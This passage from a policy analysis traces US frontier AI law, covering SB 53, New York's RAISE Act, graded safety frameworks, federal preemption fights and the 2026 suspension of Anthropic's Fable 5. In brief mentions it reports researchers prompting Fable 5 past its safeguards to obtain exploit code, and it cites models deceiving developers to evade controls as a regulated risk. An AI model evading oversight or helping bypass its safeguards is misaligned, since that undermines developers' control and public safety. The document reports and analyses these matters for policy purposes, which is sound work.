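It proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. Existing agencies might then be able to act on what they learned without new powers over AI.

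The group called thresholds imperfect but necessary. It wanted lawmakers to be able to change what the thresholds measure as well as their levels, because training compute might stop being a good guide to danger. It also cautioned against tests based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm with an influential model, but the legislature adopted a revenue test.

The group also wanted outside evaluators to examine models, with legal protection for doing so, and ways to verify developers' claims independently. California enacted the group's advice on disclosure much more fully than its advice on verification.

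### What SB 53 requires a developer to publish

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties.

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

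- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards in response to those tests;
- reviewing tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
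- protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- managing the risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The list is broad, but the law only requires a company to describe its approach to each item. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside testing, but it does not have to do any. The law also does not set the level of any threshold. It becomes strict only once the company has published its framework, because failing to comply with that framework is then a violation for which the attorney general can sue. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

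The second public document is the model report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in the "system card" that developers commonly publish with a new model, so a company that already writes good system cards has little extra work.

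California's report is less detailed than the European model report but more accessible to the public. The public always gets a summary, which the EU's Code does not guarantee, but no official automatically receives anything more detailed. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and they must keep the unredacted material for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full framework on request, but SB 53 has no such clause.

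### Internal use, false statements and incidents

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. It might deceive its developer during testing, or get around controls while doing the company's own work. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to also cover internal use. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

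These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. They also depend on the developer's diligence, since the duty is to summarise "any assessment" the company makes. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal use, but the law does not set a minimum number of assessments or say what they should test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the duty, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the reports.

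SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. On its face, the ban covers blog posts and interviews as well as the documents the law requires. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

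Finally, all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may report them too. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

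### Who may blow the whistle

Publication laws rely on employees more than other safety laws do, because outsiders cannot tell from reading a framework whether the company is following it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with power over them or over the problem if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them.

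If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. They must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

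An engineer who trains models but has no safety role is not a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting legal violations. SB 53 makes that older law more useful because breaking a published framework is now illegal, so any employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of state law. This closes much of the gap that the expert group found, but the gap remains for an engineer who sees a serious danger that breaches neither the framework nor any other law.

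The last round of amendments removed protection for contractors, who include many of the people testing models for dangerous abilities. The enacted text covers only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the law protects contractors too.

Trade groups thought the whole chapter unnecessary. They argued that existing law already protects employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct, and that researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. The second point has some merit, but the "reasonable cause to believe" standard protects an employee who turns out to be wrong.

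The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees, who fall outside SB 53's definition, and requires employers to justify any harm that follows a report. It protects reports of breaches of EU law but has no separate protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This gap matters less in Europe than it would in California because the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so an employee can often describe a neglected danger as a breach of that duty.

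### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener kept the outline of his first bill but removed most of the requirements on how safe a developer had to be. The two bills' main provisions compare as follows.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research | Planned, if funded | Planned, if funded | Kept |
| Published safety framework | Specific enough for an outsider to check | Describes the developer's approach to ten matters | Softened |
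| Dangerous use inside the company | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Risk summaries go to the state | Softened |
| Incident reports | Include theft of parameters that raises the risk of harm | Include theft only if it causes death or injury | Softened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, safety contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees with safety duties | Softened |
| Updating compute thresholds | An agency makes regulations | A department advises the legislature | Softened |
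| Honesty to the state | Yearly compliance statement signed by a senior officer | Ban on materially false statements | Replaced |
| Reasonable care against critical harm | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Dropped |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Dropped |
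| Checks on computing-cluster customers | Required | None | Dropped |
| Summary of risk assessments for each new model | No duty to publish | Published | Added |

Kohler and Klaus argue that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under common law. If they are right, the loss of the statutory duty changes less than it might seem to. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person can still sue and could try to use a developer's published framework as evidence of what the developer knew. But the state cannot use the act to go to court before anyone is hurt and argue that a release is too dangerous.

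SB 53 omits SB 1047's rule that an outsider must be able to check whether a developer is complying with its framework. The omission matters particularly because SB 53 relies on published plans and lets developers choose their own safety measures.

SB 53 was stricter two months before it passed. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), called for frameworks "in specific detail". Developers would have had to publish their assessments of internal use, with redactions. A developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to explain why it did so and describe the limits of its assessments. It would also have had to disclose how long outside testers had with the model and what restrictions it had placed on them. The July amendments added a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut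 its model down and a requirement for yearly independent audits, which would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

None of these are in the final law. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said a long list of provisions, including the audits, had been cut "to address opposition concerns". It also noted that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The law therefore reflects bargaining as well as the experts' advice.

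### Who changed sides

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 fits only some of the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and might give people a false sense of security. SB 53 keeps the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so its main duties fall on an even narrower group. His other objection, that SB 1047 applied stringent standards regardless of how people used a model, doesn't apply to SB 53, which sets hardly any standards. By then he also had a report from experts he had chosen. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

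Anthropic had given SB 1047 a hedged verdict, but it supported the new bill outright. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed disclosure in place of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the new duties would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law they "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a rule that matches its existing practice requires little change from it and binds its rivals. But the argument about competition is sound, because a developer that publishes voluntarily is at a disadvantage if others stay silent, and a legal duty removes that disadvantage.

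Much of the industry remained opposed, but in milder terms. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill, but said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The final text leaves out one of the changes they wanted, a statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

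### New York's stricter start

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled on the final text of SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored it. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required developers to have appropriate safeguards and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also forbade developers to deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

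The bill did not protect whistleblowers, although the California committee's September analysis says it did.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that the legislature pass amendments she had negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Legislators introduced the amendments in January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the original text with one copied largely from SB 53 and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

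The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that removing the deployment ban was perhaps the most significant change. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. But the final act requires a model report and regular summaries of risk from internal use, which the June bill did not.

Several differences from California remain in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended:

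- A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten matters.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can make rules to implement the act. It may consider further reporting or publication duties, including a duty to send it frameworks.
- A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts, which it must renew every two years. These developers also pay the office's costs.
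- The act has no whistleblower chapter.
- It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.
- Developers have less time to report incidents, and repeat violations carry higher penalties.

The RAISE Act's limit to New York may help it survive in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, judges can strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the act is more likely than SB 53 to withstand such a challenge, because SB 53 has no territorial limit.

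The new office's power to make rules is probably the more important difference in the long run. If frameworks are vague, New York's office could require more detail by regulation, within the purposes of the act, while California's legislature would have to pass another bill. A company that operates in both states will probably find it easiest to publish one framework for both, so readers in California would also benefit if New York required more detail.

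### What published frameworks contain

Several companies published safety frameworks before any state required them, many after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 entries, one per company and criterion, contains a score, the supporting passages, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

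Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and deciding what is acceptable | 17% | 39% |
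| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could borrow long-established practices from elsewhere. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Most frameworks focused on familiar dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and had almost nothing on how the company would discover new kinds. On loss of control, companies typically described open research problems instead of safeguards.

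The law holds companies to their own commitments, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies left themselves discretion on the points that mattered. A framework might provide that the company "may consider" pausing development, without making clear who had the final say. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. The researchers concluded that the frameworks were more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

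Low scores are unsurprising in a field this young, because the benchmark sets the standard of industries with decades of experience. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper by a team that included three of the same researchers. The grades record whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company may do more or less than it has written down. The study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it describes voluntary promises. It is a useful baseline for judging the law, but it cannot show that the law has failed.

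### The incentive to promise little

Critics can use these findings to raise a serious objection. If the law punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has an incentive to write one that is easy to comply with.

One company might promise not to release any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until outside testers confirm that its safeguards work. Another, with an equally capable model, might write only that it may delay a release where appropriate. If both are under pressure from a competitor and release without outside testing, they take the same risk, but only the first violates its framework. Before SB 53, a company that broke a specific promise risked at most some embarrassment. Such a promise now creates legal risk, so a company's lawyers have a reason to remove it.

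Defenders reply that a developer cannot leave a subject out, because the framework must address all ten and the attorney general can sue over a document that does not comply. This sets a minimum for which subjects are covered, but probably a low one for what the developer must say about each. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

A better reply is that SB 53 addresses the unexplained retreats that the graders found among companies that had already made promises. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and justify the change. It may still retreat, but its critics will know when it did so and what reason it gave. The law also bans misleading statements, so a company that writes a vague framework takes a legal risk if it then claims to have strict safeguards.

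Public comparison may also push companies to promise more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Those researchers, and legislators, can use the 54 percent figure as an argument, because each practice behind it has already been put in writing by at least one company. The strength of this pressure is uncertain, since the twelve companies were already publishing under public scrutiny when half of them scored 18 percent or less.

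These replies explain why a company would hesitate to weaken its framework, but they give it much less reason to add new promises. The California legislature could have addressed this with the checkable wording of SB 1047 or the "specific detail" of the July draft, but it enacted neither. New York's "in detail" is the closest surviving equivalent. Even under that wording, a company could write a long and careful description of a process that ends with executives doing as they see fit, unless the new office writes rules that require more.

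## The case for light national rules

New York's financial regulator may soon influence what a company in San Francisco publishes about its models. Many people in Washington and the AI industry think no state should have that kind of influence. They want Congress to set one light standard for the whole country and stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Supporters include the Trump administration; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee; many developers and investors; and free-market analysts such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank.

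### Why the country should have one rule

A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. It could not sensibly train a separate version for California, so California's rules on training also affect the model offered to customers in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. The White House relied on this point in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, which called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument is weaker for laws on how people use AI, since an employer can follow Colorado's rules on hiring software in Denver and Texas's rules in Dallas.

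A developer covered by several differing laws also has to meet the strictest version of every requirement. Today that means California's reporting channel for employees, New York's shorter deadlines for incident reports and Illinois's yearly audits. Each new law requires more drafting and legal advice, but writing a second framework for the same model probably does little to improve safety.

Thierer objects to regulating development at all. In a passage quoted in the Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047*, he faulted the bill for "treating the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky". Most of what a general model does is harmless. A duty that applies before release burdens all of that work in order to prevent harms that may never happen, while laws against fraud and hacking apply only after somebody has done something wrong.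 The White House follows the same reasoning in recommending that states keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection but not punish developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models.

If American companies release models later, patients and businesses wait longer for useful tools, and Chinese developers have more time to catch up. President Trump cited competition with China when he cancelled the signing of an AI order in May 2026. Newsday reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

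A supporter of light national rules needs two sets of arguments to succeed. The interstate argument and the burden of differing laws are reasons for a national rule, however strict, while the doubts about hypothetical harm and the fear of delay are reasons for a light rule, whoever makes it. Charlie Bullock, who works on AI safety at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees that the rules should be national but not that they should be light. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that the federal government has far more expertise and capacity than any state, and should therefore start building a serious regulator now.

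The complaint about differing laws is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but their frontier laws have grown more alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Illinois's audit requirement remains a real difference.

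### What critics learned from SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 were relieved by the veto but alarmed by how close the bill had come to becoming law. Its duties would have reached companies outside California, and most of the country's frontier developers would have followed them for all their customers. Without the veto, one state would have nearly set national policy. The Pelican Institute, a free-market group in Louisiana, called the veto a small victory in a larger war against a patchwork of state laws.

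The group wrongly claimed that the bill would have made developers guarantee that their precautions were enough to prevent harm, when the final text required reasonable care. It had a stronger objection that developers could not know in advance which precautions would satisfy a court. Either way, the bill showed how far one state's law could reach. If any large state could do this, opponents would have to win the same fight in every legislature, every year, while a single win in Congress would be much easier to defend.

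### Four attempts to restrain the states

House Republicans made the first attempt in 2025, when they put a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws into that year's budget bill. As a statute, it could have displaced state law directly. In the Senate, Cruz recast it as a condition on federal money to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Bullock later described the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing", which made it hard to defend as a national standard.

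The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, guides federal agencies but does not bind anyone outside the government. It recommends that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work.

In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by varying state laws. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to sue states, outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to publish a list of such laws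 by 11 March 2026. An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law or stop a state's attorney general from enforcing one, so its effect depends on whether the government wins in court and whether states need the federal money.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which the president could not do himself. States would keep their general laws, their power over where companies build data centres, and decisions about their own use of AI. The White House opposed a new federal body to make AI rules and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

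New York and Illinois both completed their frontier laws after the December order, despite the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. That threat may have discouraged bills in other states.

### The first case in court

The Justice Department's first target was a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated systems in areas such as hiring. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the law, which was due to take effect at the end of June, and the department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

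The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument is of little use against a law about pathogens and stolen model parameters.

The law firm Jenner & Block observed in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on trade between states. The December order had named the Commerce Clause and preemption as grounds for suing, but the government's first case did not test the interstate argument, its main argument for national rules. In late April the Commerce Department still had not published its list of onerous laws, and Jenner & Block could not tell which might be challenged next.

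No one appears to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in court so far. A challenger would probably have to argue that the laws burden interstate trade too heavily, or that requiring companies to publish information violates their freedom of speech. A preemption claim would be difficult because there is no federal statute on frontier models, so the challenger would need to find another federal law that conflicts with the state's.

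### Mythos and voluntary testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The company released it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. No American law on frontier models gave any authority the power to require this restriction. CSIS points out that another developer might have chosen differently for commercial reasons.

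Mythos made it harder to call the harms hypothetical, at least for cyberattacks. It provided much less evidence about the risk of AI-designed pathogens or of models escaping human control. But officials who had mostly discussed AI safety as an obstacle to innovation began to consider checks before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a process by which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". According to Bullock, the administration even considered mandatory licensing similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines.

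Federal testing first expanded through agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the administration's new name for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It now made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

An early version of Trump's executive order on AI safety gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). NOTUS reported that the White House withdrew that version in May after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

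The text of this order, number 14409, appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following procedure:

- Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
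- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government may together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order places the 30 days before release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than that, though news reports often described the period as a review before public release. The procedure covers only cyber capabilities, and every step is voluntary for the developer. Trump also specified that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

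Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a break with the administration's earlier approach. CSIS thought the administration still firmly favored deregulation but had reached a limit. The order supports CSIS's reading, because Trump opened it by attacking "overly burdensome regulation" and gave officials no new power to refuse a release. However, the clause on licensing limited only its own section of the order. Officials kept the powers they already had under other laws and used one of those powers ten days later.

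### The June export directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, with strong safeguards against misuse, went to the public. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

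The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argued that this posed little additional danger, reporting that all eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test addresses the right question, which is how much the bypass gave an attacker beyond what other models already offered.

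Anthropic then trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the directive stretched export law. The department relied on a statute that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. It had previously treated a model's parameters and source code as exportable, but not the model itself. It had also told companies in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014,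 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

Mayer Brown accepted that the model's reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but using that worry to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The suit was pending when the department lifted the controls.

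OpenAI faced a milder version of the same pressure. DW reported that the government asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and called the limit a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process for later releases.

### Discretion or a statute

The directive drew criticism from people who disagree about how strict AI rules should be. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter it received gave no specific details of the government's concern. Bullock objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given the company no due process, but he took no position on whether the restriction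 was justified.

Developers need to know the rules before they spend heavily on a model. SB 53 sets out what a company must publish and when. In June 2026, however, companies had no way to know how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act, what evidence would satisfy officials, or how long a suspension would last. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described concern among other developers and their customers, who had reason to wonder whether they would be next.

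Officials can respond that discretion lets them act quickly. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law in the two years since the SB 1047 veto, while the Commerce Department acted three days after the model's release. Some secrecy is also sensible, because publishing the government's cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. These are good reasons for a statute with emergency powers and classified annexes, but they do not justify making companies guess which models the process covers or how to contest a decision.

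The process stayed opaque after June. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not been released, and it was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in Europe because the AI Office can request access to a model. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, the phrase Bullock had used for the June directive.

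At the end of September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Cooperation may well be quicker and better informed than formal rules. But a company's cooperation is not entirely voluntary when it is negotiating with officials who have already shut down a competitor's product.

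### The European version

Europeans who want lighter rules object to the AI Act's timing and the amount of work it requires. They have little reason to complain about a patchwork of laws, because the Act is already one law for the whole EU. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August. Mistral signed the Code of Practice even though its head had asked for the pause.

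In November 2025 the Commission offered relief elsewhere by proposing the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It would mainly postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, a category defined by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Those duties could start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices would have until August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission reasoned that companies should not have to comply before the technical standards were ready.

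The Omnibus left the schedule for the frontier duties unchanged, and the Commission began enforcing them on time. The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

European lawmakers and the White House both say they want to reduce burdens on innovation, but they disagree about which rules to relax. European lawmakers delayed the rules for many ordinary uses of AI and left those for the most powerful models in place. The White House would let states keep general laws that cover harmful uses but stop them from regulating how companies develop models.

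### What the rules have cost

There is little evidence on how much regulation would hinder AI developers. Before the veto, critics warned that SB 1047 could halt American innovation, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. Nobody can check those predictions directly, because the bill never took effect. SB 53 left out the provisions that SB 1047's opponents feared most, so its record provides little evidence of how liability for unreasonable risk or compulsory audits would have affected developers.

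That record counts against the broader claim that any state law on frontier development would seriously slow it. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, released new frontier models in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. CSIS found that even some earlier critics of state bills now regard SB 53 as sensible and fairly light. The law can also take little effort to follow. Bullock describes xAI's published framework as bare-bones, with only cursory and general statements about how the company reduces risk, but thinks it complies. This suggests the burden is lighter than critics feared, but it also supports the complaint that the law achieves little.

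Relocation is a poor test of how much a state law burdens AI developers. SB 53 has no territorial limit, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would have no obvious way to escape it. Opponents cannot easily argue both that a state law binds companies everywhere and that companies will leave the state to avoid it. A better test would be whether investors fund fewer new developers or companies withhold models from particular markets, though it would be hard to separate the law's effect from that of chip and electricity prices.

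In Europe, most leading Western developers signed the Code, which suggests they found its terms bearable. But they might have signed even if compliance was expensive, because refusing also brought burdens. Meta's refusal is some evidence that a large developer expected the expense or legal risk of signing to outweigh the benefits.

None of this shows what compliance costs, and CSIS gives no cost figure for any of the nine frameworks it compares. A useful estimate would have to count only the work a company would not have done without the law. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, has 20 people on safety testing and documentation at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $10 million, or 2 percent of revenue. If 15 of them would have done the same work without the law, the law costs $2.5 million, or half a percent. The staffing and cost figures are invented,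 but they show how two honest estimates could differ by a factor of four. Anthropic's statement that SB 53 would formalise existing practice suggests that the lower estimate is closer for companies like it. The cost to a developer with no safety programme would be nearer the higher estimate.

Staff costs also leave out delay, which may matter more to companies racing to release models. The European Code suggests a minimum of four weeks for most evaluations, close to the federal procedure's 30 days. A developer can run such tests alongside its other preparations, so neither period necessarily adds its full length to the schedule. But for a model with strong cyber abilities, the federal procedure is not obviously less burdensome than the Code.

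The clearest interruption of service came from the federal government, and no state had asked for it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Those users lost access for nearly three weeks.

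## The case for outside audits and a power to stop a release

The Commerce Department ended public access to Fable 5 by sending a letter. Supporters of SB 1047 had also wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but through the courts and under a published standard. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and Yoshua Bengio, one of its best-known scientific defenders, argued that AI companies should not grade their own work. In his statement on the veto, Wiener said that voluntary industry commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

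On this view, a disclosure law like SB 53 doesn't go far enough. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer publishes an accurate summary of the result, but its framework leaves the final decision to its executives, who release the model anyway. The company has complied with SB 53, and the public knows about the danger, but anyone can use the model. With an outside check, someone who gains nothing from the release would review the evidence, and a power to stop the release would let somebody act on it.

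### Whether SB 1047 lost on politics

Many of the bill's defenders concluded that politics and lobbying had defeated SB 1047, and that its core should return. Much of the record supports them. Both houses had passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom did not object to audits or shutdown capability in his veto message. Opposition also led to the removal of SB 53's audit clause, even though the governor's own experts had favoured independent checks. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and kill switches, two ideas in the bill he had vetoed.

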